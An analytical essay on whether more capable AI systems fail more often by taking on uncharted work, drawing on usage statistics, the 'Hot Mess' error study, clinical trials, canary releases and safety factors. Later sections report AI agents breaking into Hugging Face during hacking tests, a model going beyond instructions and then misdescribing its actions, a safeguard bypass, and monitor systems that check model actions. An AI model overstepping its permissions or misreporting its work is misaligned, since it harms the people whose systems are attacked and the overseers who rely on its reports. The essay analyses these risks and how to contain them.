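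The first premise is that intelligence matters because it helps us do things, so knowing how to act is more important than knowing facts. One reader replied that facts reduce the number of failures it takes to learn a skill, because otherwise schools and books would be useless. juggins agrees, but thinks most theoretical knowledge came from people trying things and writing down what happened. If that is right, an AI that attempts something radically new will find no existing knowledge to help it.

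That seems too strong. The same reader thinks existing data contain a lot of unused know-how, perhaps enough to show how to do many things that nobody has tried. Another expects mistakes to almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because an AI could simulate atoms, use the results to simulate molecules, and work its way up to cells and people. A simulation of a million identical parts needs few measurements, since all the parts follow the same rules. But if the rules leave something out, as the Castle Bravo model did, every simulated part will have the same error.

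A third premise is that there will always be a harder problem. Even if this is true, nobody has to solve the harder problem. The first reader suggests that the problems that matter most to an AI might involve little of the universe's complexity, and that people might be able to solve them reliably if they had 1,000 years to think and could make 100 attempts at once.

The argument also depends on an AI taking on problems it can't yet handle reliably. A system that knew its limits could refuse them. juggins partly accepts this, and expects that an AI that knew it might destroy itself by mistake could become reluctant to do what people ask. The reader who favours simulation points out that in a universe that might last a trillion years, an AI would lose almost nothing by taking an extra 1,000 years to design its successor safely.

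Finally, juggins believes that a superintelligence could make catastrophic mistakes that people would not recognise beforehand. For example, it might accidentally kill everyone while trying out very advanced physics. But advanced mistakes can also be harmless. One reader mentions the mathematician Andrew Wiles, whose first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error that hurt nobody and that he later corrected.

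The premise about taking on unreliable work matters most, because harder problems can do harm only if someone attempts them. The size of the gap therefore depends on what people and AI systems choose to try.

### What pushes AI towards harder problems

Competition is one pressure to give AI less charted problems, because a company that limits its AI to proven tasks may lose customers to a rival that offers more. AI developers describe a similar problem with slowing down their research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads.

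People also come to trust an AI more when it succeeds on easy tasks. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were not simply paying less attention.

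People seem to supervise hard work less closely than easy work. Among customers who built their own software on Claude, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one.

Some problems go to AI because nobody else can or will solve them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how, in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the work probably would not have been done without Claude. A superhuman AI might take on diseases that no medical researcher has been able to cure. Nobody could then compare its failure rate with a human one, and even a high rate might look acceptable because the alternative was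 no treatment.

People may also respond to a safer tool by taking more risks with it. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Peltzman estimated that American drivers had offset almost all the benefit of seat belts and other compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did. A later study of taxis in Munich found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks than drivers without them and had about as many accidents.

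However, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant evidence that wearing a seat belt made people drive carelessly. Drivers may offset some safety measures much more than others, and they probably seldom cancel the whole benefit.

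System B would fail on only 0.69% of System A's work, so it would fail more often than A only if people gave it enough unfamiliar tasks to push its failure rate above A's 1.95%. That would more than cancel the benefit of using B, and even Peltzman did not find that safety equipment had increased total deaths. But drivers with better brakes mostly use the same roads, whereas an employer with a better AI can give it a completely new kind of work. The employer may also care more about B's 360 successes on unfamiliar tasks than about its failures. Chip designers made a similar choice when they used better tools to build more complicated chips.

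### What keeps AI on familiar work

Most of what people want done is routine. Even if a superhuman AI could design a new kind of power station, far more people would ask it for a recipe. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations with Claude on its consumer website from November 2025 and February 2026, and found that the average task had become slightly simpler. The later tasks were ones done by workers who earn an average of $47.90 an hour, compared with $49.30 for the earlier tasks, and a person working alone would have needed about two minutes less to do them. This was partly because programmers had moved some of their work to other Anthropic products. New users also brought more personal questions, such as ones about sports results.

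An AI can face more unfamiliar tasks even when they make up a smaller share of its work. Suppose that share falls from 5% to 4% while people use the AI twice as much. The number of unfamiliar tasks then rises by 60%, and if the AI has not improved, failures on them rise by 60% too.

Legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works less well for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 million considers a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can expect to pay at most $100,000 of it. Requiring insurance could help, but only if insurers could estimate the risk of something nobody had done before. Liability is also weaker when the harm appears decades later or nobody can prove what caused it.

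The AI may also hold itself back. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. A cautious system might also lose customers to one that asks fewer questions.

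### How errors change on harder problems

Moving an AI to harder problems may change the kind of errors it makes as well as their number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg tries two bathroom scales. One always shows 72 kg. The other shows 68 kg half the time and 72 kg the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first scale's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0% for the first scale and 100% for the second.

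Hägele and colleagues gave several AI models the same problems at least 30 times each, including science questions, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer on harder problems, so difficulty alone could explain this. The researchers also compared attempts at the same problem and found that longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

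*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the second result. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one does. The pattern would then come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it. The experiment can't rule this out.

The results on model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of models, on general-knowledge questions. Performance improved with size at every level of difficulty, and fastest on the hardest questions. As the models got larger, the share of error from variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks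 got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper gives too much weight to cases where larger models were less consistent. In another family of models, Gemma 3, the share of error from variance fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

RobertM also objects to the measure. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 of each. Total error falls from 10 to 2, but "incoherence" rises from 20% to 50%. A system that almost never failed could still have an incoherence close to 100%. One researcher, replying on behalf of the paper's team, agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

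Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments are weak evidence for that, because they used models far less capable than a superhuman AI and problems with known answers. The experiments do give some support to both parts of the selection effect. On a fixed set of questions, larger models made fewer errors, as System B would, and every model did worse on the harder questions.

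If errors vary from one attempt to the next, an AI can reduce them by trying several times. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 would leave about 1/32 of it. They point out that averaging is usually impractical for real-world actions, where nobody can reset the situation. An AI could still compare 32 plans before acting, but it would see the result of only the one it carried out.

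Missing evidence tends to cause bias, which comparing plans would not remove. If 32 copies of Lord Kelvin had calculated the age of the Earth, all of them would have left out radioactivity. A superhuman AI working on an uncharted problem might give the same wrong answer every time, and its consistency could make people trust it more.

### What records of AI use show

Some direct evidence suggests that people give harder work to more capable systems. Anthropic found that in February 2026, paying users of Claude's consumer website chose Opus, the most capable model, more often for better-paid kinds of work. They used it for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of those typical of tutors. Among customers who build their own software on Claude, the choice of model depended about twice as strongly on pay. However, pay is only a rough guide to a task's difficulty and a better guide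 to its value.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions, but only 10% of conversations in its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. People also left more decisions to Claude Code, even when the model and the kind of result they wanted were the same. For a blog post, they typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages in chat or Cowork but gave Claude Code a single instruction.

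The most ambitious tasks also got longer. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people's trust and ambition grew along with the models' ability. The typical turn barely changed, at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users joined.

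Anthropic concludes that people let its models do less on their own than the models could handle, which is the opposite of an incompetence gap. But the conclusion relies partly on an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A user who needs the work done correctly 99% of the time may be right to give the model much shorter tasks.

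Harder work does fail more often. In conversations from November 2025, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate fell as the time a person would need for the task increased. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company roughly halved its estimate of Claude's effect on productivity after it took failures into account. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do worse on messy tasks than on the tidy ones that most tests use. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

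The models seem to have improved faster than the work got harder. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks by May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

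After such a large improvement, Claude could take on many more open-ended tasks without failing more often overall. Suppose 10% of its tasks were open-ended at the start, and it failed on 5% of all other tasks throughout. When it failed on 74% of open-ended tasks, its overall failure rate would have been about 12%. Once it failed on only 24% of them, open-ended tasks would have had to make up more than 36% of its work for its overall failure rate to be higher than at the start.

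Experienced users show a similar pattern. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group brought tasks that required more education, but their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was still 3 to 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks. The experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who had less success may have stopped using it.

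People have observed both parts of the selection effect, but the claim that a more capable AI will fail more often overall is still an inference. These figures don't show it, and the success figures suggest the opposite. The figures are also limited, because nearly all come from one company that sells the systems and used Claude to judge whether Claude had succeeded, and they cover less than a year.

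The figures also measure how long, complex or well paid a task is, not how well charted it is. A 12-hour programming job can consist entirely of familiar steps, while a single choice about a new drug may have no precedent. To test the argument properly, a company would have to record how closely each task resembled earlier ones, then calculate each new model's failure rate twice, once for the work it received and once for its predecessor's mix of work. If the first rate rose from model to model while the second fell, the selection effect would have raised the failure rate by more than improvements in the models lowered it.

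## Pilots, staged rollout and safety margins

When people give an AI uncharted problems, they can limit the harm from one mistake. They can try an action on a small group first, extend it in steps, build in spare capacity, or wait until they know more. These precautions can help even if nobody knows exactly what might go wrong, but each works much better against some errors than others.

### What a pilot is worth

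Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being harmful, and that if it is, it harms everyone it reaches. Acting on the whole population at once then has an expected loss of 2% of the worst outcome. A pilot tries the action on a small part of the population first. If it covers 1% of people and reveals the harm 80% of the time, then:

expected loss = 2% × (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%) = 0.42%

In four harmful cases out of five, only the pilot group suffers. In the fifth, the pilot misses the harm and everyone suffers.

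| Pilot | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1% of people, reveals harm 80% of the time | 0.42% |
| 0.1% of people, reveals harm 80% of the time | 0.40% |
| 1% of people, reveals harm 95% of the time | 0.12% |
| 10% of people, reveals harm 95% of the time | 0.29% |
| 1% of people, but the harm appears only at full scale | 2% |

Almost all the remaining loss in the second row comes from harm that the pilot misses, so better detection would help far more than a smaller pilot group.

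If the harm appears only at full scale, the pilot will seem to succeed without reducing the risk. Passing an ordinary pilot lowers the chance that the action is harmful from 2% to about 0.4%, but the chance stays at 2% if the pilot could not have revealed the harm. People who don't realise this may become less careful. If half of the possible harms would appear only at full scale, the expected loss with the pilot is 1.2%.

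### Clinical trials

Drug developers test a new medicine on larger and larger groups. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, phase II trials up to several hundred, and phase III trials up to several thousand. Doctors continue to report side effects after the drug is on sale.

Many cancer trials use the "3+3" rule to raise the dose. Doctors give three patients a low dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher one. If one of the three has a severe side effect, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if all three of them are fine. Two severe reactions at any dose stop the increase. (Since TGN1412 injured six men who had received it minutes apart, regulators have also advised trial units to dose one volunteer first and wait.)

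The rule limits how many patients get hurt, but groups this small measure risk poorly. A dose that severely harms 40% of patients still has a 31% chance of passing:

0.6³ + (3 × 0.4 × 0.6²) × 0.6³ = 0.31

In many larger drug trials, an independent committee reviews the results while the trial is running. It can recommend stopping if the drug is clearly doing harm, or if it works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong.

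These stages did not prevent the failure of rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a three-year trial of about 2,600 people found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By then, tens of millions of people had taken it. The extra risk was about 7 cases per 1,000 patients per year, so a three-month trial that gave the drug to 500 people would have produced only about one extra case, which would have gone unnoticed because heart attacks are common.

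### Gradual software release

Software companies can run much larger pilots in much less time. In a canary release, a company installs a new version on perhaps 1% of its servers and compares it with the old one. If errors or crashes exceed a set limit, a program restores the old version. Otherwise the company installs the new version on the remaining servers in steps.

For example, if the old version fails on one request in 1,000, then 100,000 requests should produce about 100 failures. A rule that stops the release at 150 failures would hardly ever stop a new version that is no worse than the old one, and would almost always stop one that fails twice as often. But it would probably miss a new bug that affects one request in a million.

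It would also miss a bug in code that nobody uses during the rollout. In May 2025 Google added a feature to the system that checks requests to its cloud services, and installed it region by region without trouble. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. When someone made such a change on 12 June, it spread around the world within seconds, and the system crashed in every region.

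Restoring an old version may not repair the damage either. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, because it did not roll out that type of update in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

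### Staged access to AI models

In 2026, AI developers gave selected users early access to models that were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company then extended access to about 150 more organisations.

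On 9 June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, while Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, was available to everyone. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either. The company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so it considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and general access returned on 1 July. The earlier stages could not have revealed much about this weakness, because the partners had used models with fewer safeguards.

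In late June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to 20 partners that the government had approved, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. The company acknowledged that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow", and promised to respond quickly to problems that users found later.

OpenAI slowed down with GPT-6 Astra because of what the model could do, before it had evidence that the model had caused harm. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a level of hacking ability it calls Critical, and introduced stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model reached this level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get its advanced hacking abilities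 first, and more defenders would follow. Other AI systems check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised, though stopping an action does not undo the effects it has already had.

OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before public release. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done.

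Staged access did not prevent the best-known accidents of 2026, because they happened during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the test ran without them. Afterwards OpenAI paused much of this work and examined each type separately before allowing it to restart, which was a kind of staged rollout inside the company.

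The companies designed these stages mainly to prevent misuse and unauthorised actions. The same approach could also limit mistakes, but it would need different criteria for stopping. For instance, a hospital testing a diagnostic AI on one ward would have to count wrong diagnoses.

### Safety factors and the Comet

A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the maximum load it should carry. A beam that can hold 15 tonnes and should carry at most 10 has a safety factor of 1.5.

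Engineers choose the safety factor by considering how much loads and materials vary, how bad a failure would be and how much extra strength costs. Suppose the load on a beam averages 100 units and its strength averages 150, a safety factor of 1.5. The two vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 14. The beam breaks if the gap falls below zero, and the probability of that is about 1 in 5,000. It would be about 1 in 26 with a factor of 1.25 and about 1 in a trillion with a factor of 2.

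Aircraft structures usually have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. This figure dates from the 1930s and comes in large part from experience with earlier aircraft. A much larger margin would make aircraft too heavy. Weight matters less for the ropes of a passenger lift, which often have a factor of around ten. Engineers can calculate known loads well enough to manage with a small margin. In 2006, Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke at about 1.45 times the expected maximum load, only 3% below the target.

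The one-in-a-trillion figure covers only the risk that the load exceeds the strength used in the calculation. If rust or some other process the engineers left out also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the beam, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. Raising the safety factor from 2 to 3 would barely change that total, unless the extra steel also slowed the rust.

The designers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, tested a section of its cabin at twice the normal air pressure to ensure a generous margin against high pressure. They then tested the same section under repeated changes in pressure, and it survived about 18,000 cycles. But in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights, because repeated changes in pressure had made cracks grow in the metal. The high-pressure test had strengthened the metal around the test section's weak points, so the second test overstated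 how many flights the cabin could survive.

AI developers also use safety margins. Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than any earlier model and so produced more false alarms. Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology to allow more harmless requests. Like extra steel in a beam, a wide margin works well against small errors in a known direction. It would not stop what the company calls a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the filters for a whole class of harmful requests.

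### Spare parts that fail together

Redundancy means having more parts than the job requires, so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose a reactor needs one working pump, and each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. With three pumps whose failures are independent, all three would fail only once in a billion attempts.

If 5% of pump failures have a cause that affects all the pumps, such as a flood or the same faulty part, then all three fail together about once in 20,000 attempts. A fourth pump of the same kind would hardly help, but a different kind of pump in a different building might, because fewer causes would affect both it and the others.

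At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators. The one that kept working was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. It supplied two of the plant's six reactors, and neither melted down.

Copies of an AI, like identical pumps, can all fail for the same reason. If a hospital asked ten copies to check a treatment plan, they might catch a careless slip, but all ten would probably miss a fact that was absent from their training data. An AI trained on different data, or a doctor who had examined the patient, would be a better check.

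### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to do something irreversible now. If they judge a choice only by the average outcome they expect today, they ignore the value of being able to change their minds.

In a hypothetical example, a government could build a dam that would flood a valley. The dam would be worth $10 million in each of two periods. The untouched valley is worth $9 million in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth $2 million or $16 million, perhaps depending on whether a rare plant there yields a medicine, so its average value is again $9 million.

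| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | $20 million |
| Never build | 9 | 9 on average | $18 million |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | 10 or 16, so 13 on average | $22 million |

The dam is worth more than the valley on average, but a government that waits can build it if the plant proves useless and keep the valley if it doesn't. If the government waited without learning anything, it would build in the second period and get $19 million in total. The information is therefore worth $3 million, an amount economists call the quasi-option value.

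It is not worth paying more than this to wait. If the dam would provide $15 million of benefit in the first period by preventing a flood, building now would bring in $25 million and waiting only $22 million. Waiting is also pointless if no useful information will arrive. Nobody learns how a new drug affects people by leaving it unused, and a pilot is often the cheapest way to find out.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the action in the pilot calculation is a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a month if it is safe, but would kill 100,000 people if it is unsafe and everyone takes it. The pilot reduces the expected loss from 2,000 lives to 416, a saving of 1,584. Each month of delay loses about 980 lives in expectation, since there is a 98% chance that the treatment is safe. A pilot that delays the treatment by more than about seven weeks therefore does more harm than good.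 If the possible harm were ten times larger, it would be worth waiting up to 16 months.

AI developers make similar complaints about delay. OpenAI objected that limiting GPT-5.6 to approved partners kept it from people who defend computers against attacks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" of holding models back. Anthropic still began waiting 14 days in November 2026 before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait slows development regardless, but it has the kind of value Arrow and Fisher described only if the company can learn something in those 14 days that might change its decision.

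### When small steps do not help

Some actions are harmless until they reach a certain scale. If a street's transformer can supply 14 electric-car chargers at once, a pilot with one charger per street will show no problem. Gradual expansion works better, because the first street to install 15 will probably lose power before the rest of the city does. An engineer could prevent even that outage by adding up the loads beforehand. The danger is greatest when nobody knows where the threshold is and there is only one system to test. This is true of the climate, where small aerosol trials would reveal little.

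Some harms appear too late for any practical pilot to detect. From about 1940, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, mostly in their teens and early twenties. A pilot would have needed to run for about two decades to detect this. A trial published in 1953 had already shown that DES did not prevent miscarriages, which was reason enough to stop, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

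A pilot of anything that spreads by itself, such as a gene drive, may become a full release. Something that starts with 1% of a population and doubles every month would reach all of it in less than seven months. Even if the pilot revealed the harm on the first day, the expected loss would still be 2% unless someone could stop the spread. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly between computers. He set it to copy itself too often onto machines that already had it, and it disrupted thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet.

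When companies compete, one careless company can undo much of what the careful ones achieve. Suppose five companies each plan an action with the same 2% risk of harming everyone. If all five run the pilot described earlier, their expected losses add up to about 2.1%. If one skips it, the total rises to about 3.7%, and that company accounts for more than half. It may also reach customers first, which would put pressure on the others to skip their pilots next time.

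The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. OpenAI wants shared rules that would require every company to show it has sufficient safeguards before exceeding certain capability levels. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days his company, Anthropic, has adopted. The gap is consistent with waiting being less of a disadvantage when competitors must wait too, though Anthropic also describes its shorter period as a first step that it may lengthen.

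### Who decides that a pilot has succeeded

A superhuman AI could probably design much better pilots than people do. It could run them where harm would appear first, look for early signs that people would miss, and work out how long to wait. In the pilot calculation, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would cut the expected loss by about 70%. When no pilot could detect the likely harm, the AI might recognise this and abstain or ask for help.

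A superhuman AI might also have good reason to run fewer pilots. If better reasoning reduced the chance of harm from 2% to 0.1%, the same pilot would lower the expected loss by only 0.08 percentage points, which might not justify a long delay. But this argument depends on the 0.1% estimate being right. A pilot is most useful when the AI has overlooked something, and in those cases its estimate would make the pilot look unnecessary. People could therefore require pilots for some kinds of action however confident the AI is.

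The AI that proposed an action would also be a poor sole judge of the pilot's results, even if it was honest, because it would interpret them using the theory the pilot was meant to test. Merck had an early warning about its painkiller rofecoxib in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 people. Those who took rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. The company argued that naproxen must be protecting people's hearts. That was possible, but rofecoxib stayed on sale for four more years.

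It helps to decide before a pilot begins what result would stop it, and to have someone independent measure the results. AI companies have started to accept outside assessment. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let the research organisation METR assess its models and safety practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI made a similar promise but had not named any partners or said what access they would have.

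Critics doubt this goes far enough. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, nobody outside the company could check the original date, and Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The post accepts that a delay probably happened, because Anthropic also disclosed one to investors, and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

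Outside judges can also disagree with the developer about what counts as a failure, as the US government and Anthropic apparently did over Fable 5. Such disagreements are easier to settle when the result is simple to observe. People can count deaths in a drug trial without understanding how an AI designed the drug. But if an AI released the plastic-eating microbe described earlier, an ecologist might not recognise the first signs of harm. People might then need a second AI to judge the pilot, and it might miss the same signs as the first if both had learned from the same data.
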